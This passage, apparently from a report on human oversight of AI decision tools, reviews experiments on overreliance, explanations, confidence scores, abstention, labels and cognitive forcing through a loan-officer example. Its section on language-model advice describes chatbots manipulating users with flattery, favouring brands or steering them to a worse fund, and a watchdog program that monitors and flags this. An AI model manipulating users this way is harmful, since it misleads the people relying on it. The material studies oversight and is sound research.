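Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right decisions that the user keeps when the tool gives wrong advice, here 14 of 16, or 88 per cent. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong decisions that she changes when the tool gives right advice, here 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Both measures exclude files on which she and the tool agreed from the start. By the usual definition she over-relied six times, but she gave up a right answer in only two of those cases. In the other four, her decision was already wrong before she saw the advice,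 so she needs better training or better information about the applicant, and a warning about automation bias would do little to prevent such errors.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these measures alongside simpler ones. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the tool's, which is 84 per cent for Officer A. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the tool's answer. Officer A did so in 14 of 46 cases, or 30 per cent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that switching shows how far people rely on a tool, not whether they should. If all 14 of Officer A's switches had been to wrong recommendations, her switch fraction would still be 30 per cent.

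RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed influential features, meaning people took more good advice. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning people took more bad advice. A combined score can hide this kind of pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. The more important result for oversight is how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

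A high RSR, the rate at which people keep a right judgment against wrong advice, doesn't by itself show good oversight, because it may only mean that they are stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. People kept a right judgment against wrong advice in 80 per cent of cases, but adopted right advice that contradicted them in only 34 per cent. Since they also switched to wrong advice 20 per cent of the time, they were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong than people who switch equally often in both cases.

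These measures require the officer to commit to a judgment before she sees the advice, as participants did in 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This requirement changes the interface, so the results may not hold for a screen that shows the score first. Twenty of the experiments also relied on novices, many of them online workers with nothing at stake in the decision.

### Two standards of success

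Even with good measures, the bank has to decide what counts as a pass. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a study of physicians using a failing heart-sound classifier, sets out two possible criteria. The person and the tool together should do better than the tool alone, or they should do no worse than the person without the tool.

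Officer A's first decisions were right on 166 of the 200 files, or 83 per cent. Suppose a faulty update later cuts the tool's accuracy to 60 per cent and she keeps trusting it too much.

| | Tool alone | Officer alone | Together | Beats the tool? | At least as good as the officer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 83% | 88% | No | Yes |
| After the update | 60% | 83% | 75% | Yes | No |

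If a bank checks only whether a loan officer using the tool outperforms the tool alone, she would fail while the tool is working well and pass when it malfunctions. That test is right if the bank would otherwise let the tool decide by itself. If the bank would otherwise have no tool, the right test is whether the officer does at least as well with the tool as without it. This second test also protects applicants against a tool that makes good officers' decisions worse.

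The same screen design can improve officers' results when the tool works well and worsen them when it malfunctions. A screen that encourages officers to defer to the tool brings their results closer to 90 per cent before the update and closer to 60 per cent after it. One that encourages them to rely on their own judgment has the opposite effect in each case. Because malfunctions can occur without warning, the bank should test its screen both with the tool working properly and with it malfunctioning.

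Meeting both criteria means that the person and the tool together outperform whichever is better alone, which researchers call complementary performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations seldom produce it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds an upper benchmark, the best result achievable by combining the person's judgment with the tool's. Before the update, Officer A disagreed with the tool on 46 files, and the tool was right on 30 of them. Somebody who knew only the two verdicts would do best to side with the tool every time, for a score of 90 per cent. To do better, Officer A has to use something else in the file to work out which 16 disagreements she is right about.

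All of these comparisons also depend on how harmful a missed error is relative to a wrong override. Officer A is less accurate than the tool, but if a missed error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong override, her mistakes do less total harm than the tool's 20 errors would.

### Usability, workload and trust

Seeded-error tests are expensive, so many teams ask users about the interface instead. With the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with ten statements, such as that the system is needlessly complex or that most people would learn it quickly. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100, which isn't a percentage. The average product scores about 68. The scale is quick and works well for finding out whether people can operate a screen, but none of its statements is about noticing that the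 system is wrong.

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1988 to measure workload. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which contributed most to the workload, but many researchers skip this step and average the ratings. An overseer's low score is hard to interpret. If she reviews tax returns, the screen may have made them easy to check, or she may have stopped checking them. Her rating of her own performance doesn't help distinguish the two, because nobody has told her about the errors she missed.

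Time on task is also ambiguous. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and the two groups were about equally accurate. A manager might consider the slower design wasteful, while someone worried about officers losing their judgment might prefer it. Time is more informative when the log breaks it down, for instance into seconds spent with the tax returns open.

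Trust questionnaires measure how far people believe they can depend on the tool. A high rating is a good sign only if the tool is dependable, and a single rating for the whole tool cannot show whether the officer trusts it on the files where trust is warranted. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and it does not show whether the advice they followed was good.

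### When people prefer the worse interface

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that ratings can mislead. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations and was wrong on six. Its recommendations were explained in two ways, and each of the 65 people in the main group saw both. One explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

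When the AI was right, explaining its answer with photographs worked about as well as listing ingredients. When it was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and 48 per cent with the list. The photographs could make a mistake easy to see, as when a plate of churros appeared beside pictures of sweet potato fries. Yet 65 per cent of the participants trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, 68 per cent found it more helpful and 63 per cent preferred it. A team that chose by questionnaire would have picked the explanation that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results, though the participants were online workers judging photographs of food rather than professionals judging cases.

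The researchers also tried a proxy task, an easier exercise used in place of the real decision. Another 183 people saw the correct fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either explanation, so the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point gap found in the real task. Unlike participants in the real task, most (62 per cent) preferred the photographs. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it. A loan officer may therefore be able to predict a tool's score perfectly but never check whether it is right when making a decision.

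Ratings and results also differed in a study of loan decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, improved accuracy even though people found them less understandable.

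Ratings are still useful because officers who hate a screen will look for ways around it. To find out why an officer accepted a wrong recommendation, testers often use the think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, but this may change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real meal task, eight preferred the photographs. This matched the proxy group's preference, not that of the people who had done the same task in silence. The sample is small, but the researchers' suspicion that talking makes people think harder is plausible. The bank could have its officers take the seeded-error test in silence, then replay a recording of the screen and ask about the files they got wrong. Their memories would be less exact, but the questions could not affect how many errors they caught.

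## Experiments on what the interface shows

A bank that has planted errors in a set of files can change one thing on the screen and count how many errors its officers catch. Most experiments of this kind add information, such as an explanation of why the tool produced its output, a confidence score, or a link to the evidence it used.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks in which people choose from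 fixed options, such as approving or denying a loan.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a detectable difference to these results. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 69 per cent. When the same researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and advise researchers to spend less effort on explanations and confidence displays.

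The evidence on explanations does not fully support that advice. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, so differences between their tasks could mask an effect. It also treats all kinds of explanation alike, and it measures performance, which an explanation could improve while making people miss more errors. In the earlier example, Officer B made more correct decisions than Officer A but missed twice as many errors.

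The same problem affects a newer result that is more favourable to explanations. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But where the AI is better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will produce such a gain. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result applies better to a tool that drafts a credit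 report than to one that only calculates a score.

Interfaces usually show a prediction and its explanation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed a user's mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two by revealing them in stages, and concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

### What the loan officer would see

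In the roofer's case, the tool recommends refusal because it has processed only three winter bank statements. The table shows six ways to change the officer's screen.

| Element | What the screen shows | How it could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Monthly income: −31 points; no missed repayments: +12" | Income decided the result, so income is what to check |
| Similar cases | Four past applicants whom the tool treats as alike | All four had permanent jobs, and the roofer's work is seasonal |
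| Counterfactual | "Had income been 30% higher, the tool would recommend approval" | His average income over the year is above that level |
| Confidence score | "Refuse: 84% confident" | A low figure would suggest a closer look |
| Cited sources | A written reason with links to the bank statements | The links lead only to winter months |
| Withheld advice | "No recommendation for this file" | The officer has no wrong advice to follow |

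Each of these works only if the officer takes the next step and opens the tax returns.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking the AI's advice as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit, and accept the advice when checking isn't worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking less work than doing the task unaided, but should make no difference if checking the explanation takes as much work as the task itself.

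In five studies of whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, participants could check the suggestion only by solving the maze, which was easy on a grid of 10 by 10 squares and laborious on one of 50 by 50. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so they could find the error by following the line. Others received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the maze.

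The account also fits the meal experiment described earlier, since a mismatched photograph makes a mistake easy to see. However, the maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation of a wrong answer always contains proof that it is wrong. The feature weights on the roofer's screen would accurately describe a bad calculation without showing any sign of the error.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems*, seems to point the other way. In it, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI gave them advice that was right half the time, and 102 of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the advice. People who rated the AI as more transparent were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice (a standardised effect of 0.17). Perceived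 transparency had a direct protective effect of 0.26, but people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent, which added 0.21 to the effect, and held it more responsible for the outcome, which added 0.22. Together these outweighed the protective effect.

This evidence against explanations is weaker than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the feature weights, but not how transparent participants thought the AI was. The correlation between seeing the weights and switching to wrong advice was 0.105, and with 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. Participants also rated transparency after the twelve decisions, so those who had followed the AI may have been inclined to call it clear.

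The cost-of-checking account explains why the weights failed to help. Someone who learns that mileage lowered the estimate still has to work out what the car is worth, so checking is no cheaper than before. To explain why overreliance rose with perceived transparency, the account has to include trust and responsibility. One way to write this down is that an officer checks a recommendation when

q × d × B > C

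where q is the chance, in her opinion, that the tool is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is what catching an error is worth to her, and C is the effort of checking. Suppose she puts q at 0.1 and d at 0.8, and would spend 40 minutes to avoid a wrong decision. A check is then worth 3.2 minutes to her. She won't spend eight minutes reading the whole file, but she will spend one minute following a link to the tax returns. If a polished explanation persuades her that the tool is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, however, the check is worth about 40 seconds and she will skip even the link. Believing that the tool's makers will take the blame has the same effect, by lowering B.

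An explanation can thus make checking easier and make it seem less necessary. But the formula has four adjustable quantities, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers could test it properly by recording whether participants opened the evidence, as well as what they decided.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Similar loan applicants are harder to compare than photographs of meals. The officer would have to notice that the four past applicants were salaried, which she can do quickly only if the screen shows their occupations. The examples also leave out every roofer the bank wrongly refused, because the bank knows how a loan turned out only if it made one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that examples can also lead people to accept more wrong advice.

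A counterfactual gives the officer a specific figure to compare with the file. If the tool would have approved the roofer with 30 per cent more income, she can look up his yearly average and see whether it is that high. Cau and Spano's loan experiment, covered in a later section, found that counterfactuals improved accuracy. But a counterfactual describes what would change the tool's output, which may have little to do with whether the applicant can repay. For example, being told that the tool would have approved the applicant if he had banked with the lender for two more years gives the officer nothing to check.

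### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the recommendations marked 80 per cent are right. The officer can then use the score to decide how much evidence she needs before overriding. If overriding a right recommendation is as serious as accepting a wrong one, the strength of evidence needed equals the odds that the recommendation is right. At 95 per cent confidence, those odds are 95 to 5, so the evidence in the file should be at least 19 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. At 60 per cent, 1.5 times as likely is enough.

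In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict a stranger's income with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence scores helped participants match their trust to its reliability on each case, but did not make their predictions more accurate. One likely reason is that the same cases are hard for both people and the AI, so people do no better when a low score leads them to rely on their own judgment.

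The roofer's case shows a different weakness, because the tool calculates its confidence from the same three statements as its recommendation. If those statements show a clear fall in income, its confidence may be high because the calculation doesn't account for the missing nine months. A general warning about AI error doesn't depend on the tool detecting its own errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments set in a medical context and found that they reduced how much people adopted the AI's biases. However, the officer couldn't use such a warning to identify which of her forty files to reopen.

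### Withholding advice

Instead of showing a low confidence score, the tool could abstain, giving no recommendation when its confidence is low. Suppose the bank's tool abstains on 30 of the 200 test files, and these include 12 of its 20 errors. Only 8 of the remaining 170 recommendations are wrong. The officer has fewer errors to catch, but the tool made them with high confidence, and she has more reason to assume that any recommendation she sees is sound. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as serious as overriding a right one, she should now override only when the evidence is about 20 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, compared with 9 times before.

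Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how an AI's abstention on some decisions affects people's response to the advice it does give. They analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available". The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

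| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The fall in the larger group could easily be chance, and the two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample. Abstention seems mainly to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Acceptance rose from 61 to 67 per cent among experts who sometimes got no advice. The latter also reported less mental effort, but this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

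The experiment did not test wrong advice, which is the most important case for oversight. The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. The researchers withheld advice at random to keep its quality the same in both groups. If the bank's tool abstained in some cases and its confident recommendations were sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could lead experienced officers to catch fewer errors.

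### Advice written by language models

A language model could write the officer a paragraph on why the roofer is a poor risk and answer her questions about it. Written explanations are easy to read, but a model can write them equally fluently for right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect in a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

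Both findings fit the explanation based on the effort of checking. A link takes the reader to the evidence, and a contradiction shows that something is wrong without further search. The bank can require the tool to link every claim about income to the statement behind it. The bank can't make the model contradict itself whenever it is wrong, but software could compare the draft with the file and highlight a sentence such as "income is falling" if the tax returns show steady earnings. The links also need testing, because officers may assume from their presence that somebody has checked the facts.

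Conversation can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for one answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people could not tell the accurate assistant from the inaccurate one. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than a one-line hint.

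Loan officers are much like the participants who got no feedback, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Unlike the participants, they have a file to consult, and they know more about lending than most students know about physics. Even so, having the evidence available may not be enough. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it recommended that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it recommended the worse one.

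Immediate alerts from separate software may help users resist manipulation by a chatbot. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors a chatbot and alerts the user to manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In an experiment with 150 people in five groups, those who received no alerts followed 71.7 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, while those who received immediate alerts followed 53.7 per cent. Requiring a written response to each alert brought no clear further benefit.

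In every group, most participants never marked any of the chatbot's messages as manipulative, so the alerts changed what people did without making them better at reporting the problem. This matters because the bank needs officers to report faults as well as avoid them. The 18-point drop covers only manipulative recommendations, and an alert that made people suspicious of everything would produce the same figure. A test at the bank should therefore include false alarms and count how many correct recommendations officers reject after them.

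### Labels

The simplest addition to a screen is a line stating that a recommendation comes from an AI. Comparisons of human and AI advisers cannot isolate the effect of this line, because the advice also differs. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people trusted language-model advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent, but this may be because the models argued better.

To isolate a label's effect, researchers have to attach different labels to the same content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this with messages about public policy in an experiment with 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The effect was the same whether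 the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. Greubel and colleagues likewise found that their chatbot was just as influential when they presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest.

These experiments measured persuasion, whereas an overseer has to correct a specific mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test that kind of correction. The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and examined the mark each expert gave after reviewing it. The screen showed everything the experts needed to see the error. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports a sample of 1,339 working teachers in Greece and describes an exercise that deserved eight points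 but carried a score of five.

The researchers also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. If every score had been too harsh, a generous teacher who raises every mark would have seemed good at catching errors. The bank could copy the design by planting both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and telling half its officers that the recommendations come from a junior underwriter. If officers correct fewer errors under one label, the bank will know the label is responsible. A label alone doesn't make checking easier, so there is little reason to expect it to improve error detection much.

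### Evidence about the case

All six elements in the table are about the tool's output. The screen could instead give the officer more information about the applicant. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

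The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. A loan officer makes the second mistake if she looks at the winter statements, thinks the roofer's income is low, and takes the tool's refusal as confirmation. Both judgments are based on the same three months, so their agreement adds very little. If the interface showed "Based on bank statements for December to February; tax returns not used", she would know about the overlap and which document to open next.

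## Experiments on what the interface asks the overseer to do

A note about which documents the tool used helps only an officer who reads it. The bank could instead change the steps between opening a file and signing the decision, so that the officer has to think before accepting a recommendation. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term they took from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

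The usual argument for cognitive forcing is based on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. People make most decisions the fast way because it takes little effort and usually works. An officer with forty files a day is therefore unlikely to weigh every recommendation. She forms a general opinion of the tool and then follows or ignores it out of habit. Interrupting her at the moment of decision might break that habit even if an explanation does not.

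| Form | What the loan officer does | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Enters her own decision, then sees the recommendation | She has a view to compare with the tool's |
| Delay | Waits 30 seconds with the file open before the recommendation appears | She starts forming a view while she waits |
| Advice on request | Clicks a button if she wants the recommendation | She may read advice more carefully, and resent it less, if she asked for it |
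| Questioning prompt | Answers a question about the recommendation, such as what it assumes | The question directs her to a possible weak point |
| Comments on her reasoning | Writes down her decision and reasons, and the tool comments on them | She develops her own decision instead of judging the tool's |

### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested showing an AI's advice after participants had given their own answer, after a 30-second delay, or only on request. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and offered four substitutes, with figures for carbohydrate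 and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it did not detect the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

The researchers compared the three forcing designs with two that showed the advice and explanation immediately, one of which also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Some participants also answered without any AI.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
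|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed its mistake from 64 to 48 per cent and more than tripled the share who picked the right ingredient. But people without AI did much better on the same questions. The three forms of forcing did not differ detectably.

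Forcing also failed to improve overall accuracy. The gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, though the estimate is rough and the difference may be due to chance. If the same effects held at the bank, where the tool is wrong on 100 files in 1,000, forcing would produce 19 more correct decisions on those 100 files and 45 fewer on the other 900. It would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about 2.4 times the damage of a wrong override.

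Buçinca and colleagues suggest reducing this drawback by using forcing only in the few cases where software predicts that it will help, but they did not test this. If the bank's software chose files for forcing based on the tool's confidence, it could skip the roofer's file, because the tool's confidence may be high for his three winter statements.

People also rated the forcing designs slightly worse. On five-point scales, they rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Their trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were also lower, but these differences could be chance. They did not find the task more difficult. The paper describes a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. Part of its evidence is that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, but that could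 happen with any design, since trusting people follow more advice.

The researchers then split participants at the median score on four questions about need for cognition.

| | Low: advice at once | Low: forcing | High: advice at once | High: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |
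| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.56 |
| Would use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3.75 | 3.44 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The result for complete answers supports this, since only the high group's gain was statistically significant. But the gains for picking the right ingredient were similar (21 and 17 points), and the researchers tested for a gain within each group without testing whether the two gains differed.

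Knowledge may explain part of the difference. When the AI was wrong, people low in need for cognition chose a different wrong ingredient almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent in the high group. They had rejected the bad advice but could not find the right answer, and a delay or extra click would not have taught them which food contains more carbohydrate. Ratings also fell only in the high group, so a bank that asked its officers whether to keep the forcing step might get the most complaints from the officers the step helped most. Later experiments have re-examined whether need for cognition changes the effect.

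### Doctors and a failing tool

In their heart-sound study, Schlicker and colleagues tested the answer-first design on people with medical training, using a tool that gradually stopped working. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians, some of them senior. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings through headphones, looked at two visualisations of each recording, and classified it as normal or abnormal.

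The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. They then set its verdicts by hand so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as a further sign that the AI was malfunctioning. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own classification and rated their confidence, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

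Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the answer-first group did before seeing the AI's verdicts, so performance in every block failed one of the two criteria for successful oversight. The unassisted answers showed no detectable decline, which suggests that the later recordings were no harder. Only six people (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed the decline.

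Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the share of errors people corrected. It was 52 per cent in the group that answered first and 65 per cent in the group that saw the advice first, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The effect of the AI's decline differed between the groups by more than chance would normally produce (p = 0.037). The gap in the last block is less certain on its own, because with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that answering first protects people from a failing tool, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

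Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI. In the answer-first group, physicians' confidence in their initial answers had fallen by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. The researchers think the advertised 96 per cent may have made the AI seem more authoritative than it was.

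A calculation shows how much that figure could matter. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, she should put the odds that the AI is right at 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or 8 to 1, so changing her answer is reasonable. If she knew that the AI was right only half the time, the odds would be 3 to 1 in her favour. Answering first shows her that they disagree, but she still needs a way to tell who is wrong.

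In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already settled on the bread could see that bread was missing from the list. The physicians could only replay a recording they had already heard. This may be why forcing helped in one experiment and not in the other, but the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and comparison groups. The loan officer's position is closer to that of the people judging meals, provided she can open the tax returns when she and the tool disagree.

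Answering first also produces a record that software could use to detect a malfunction. If the physician is right 75 per cent of the time, she will disagree with a tool that is 90 per cent accurate on about 3 recordings in 10. She will disagree on 4.5 in 10 if the tool is 60 per cent accurate, and on 7.5 in 10 if it is always wrong. A message that disagreements had doubled might prompt her, or her hospital, to check the tool, but the trial didn't include one. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators, explanations and monitoring by hospitals and developers, but did not test these either.

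The design limits what the trial can show about real clinics. The AI always got worse in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and it got worse much faster than most tools would. The last block combined wrong verdicts with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot say which had more effect. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. With more clinical information they might have caught more errors, while a busy ward might have made them miss more. The researchers add that answering first takes time but may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which would be a reason to use it even without a gain in accuracy.

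In a study of meal planning for people with diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025, *Engaging with AI*) had 108 people answer 20 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants gave up 94 of their 203 initially correct answers. The researchers then added a further feature to the screen, with 18 people per design. Neither questions from the AI nor asking users how confident they were detectably improved accuracy, but a useful effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

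### Questions about a plan

The content of a question may matter more than whether the interface includes one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an experiment with 214 people who reviewed AI-written documents. Many AI writing tools first list the steps they will follow. A tool that drafts credit reports might list "Calculate monthly income from the bank statements" as its first step. A reviewer who spots a bad step can reject the report without checking every sentence.

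Each participant reviewed a plan and a draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, and irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, answered the questions for their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers read the feedback to see who had found the error.

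One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, by picking from a list or writing an answer. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

In the roofer's case, an assumption question would be "What does the tool take for granted when it calculates income from three statements?" The obvious answer is that he earns the same all year, an assumption the officer can check. A "what if" question would be "What happens if the income figure is wrong?" She could correctly answer that the recommendation might change and still not learn whether the figure is wrong.

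The results partly support this reasoning. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed detectably from the control group, so the experiment does not show that assumption questions are better than no questions.

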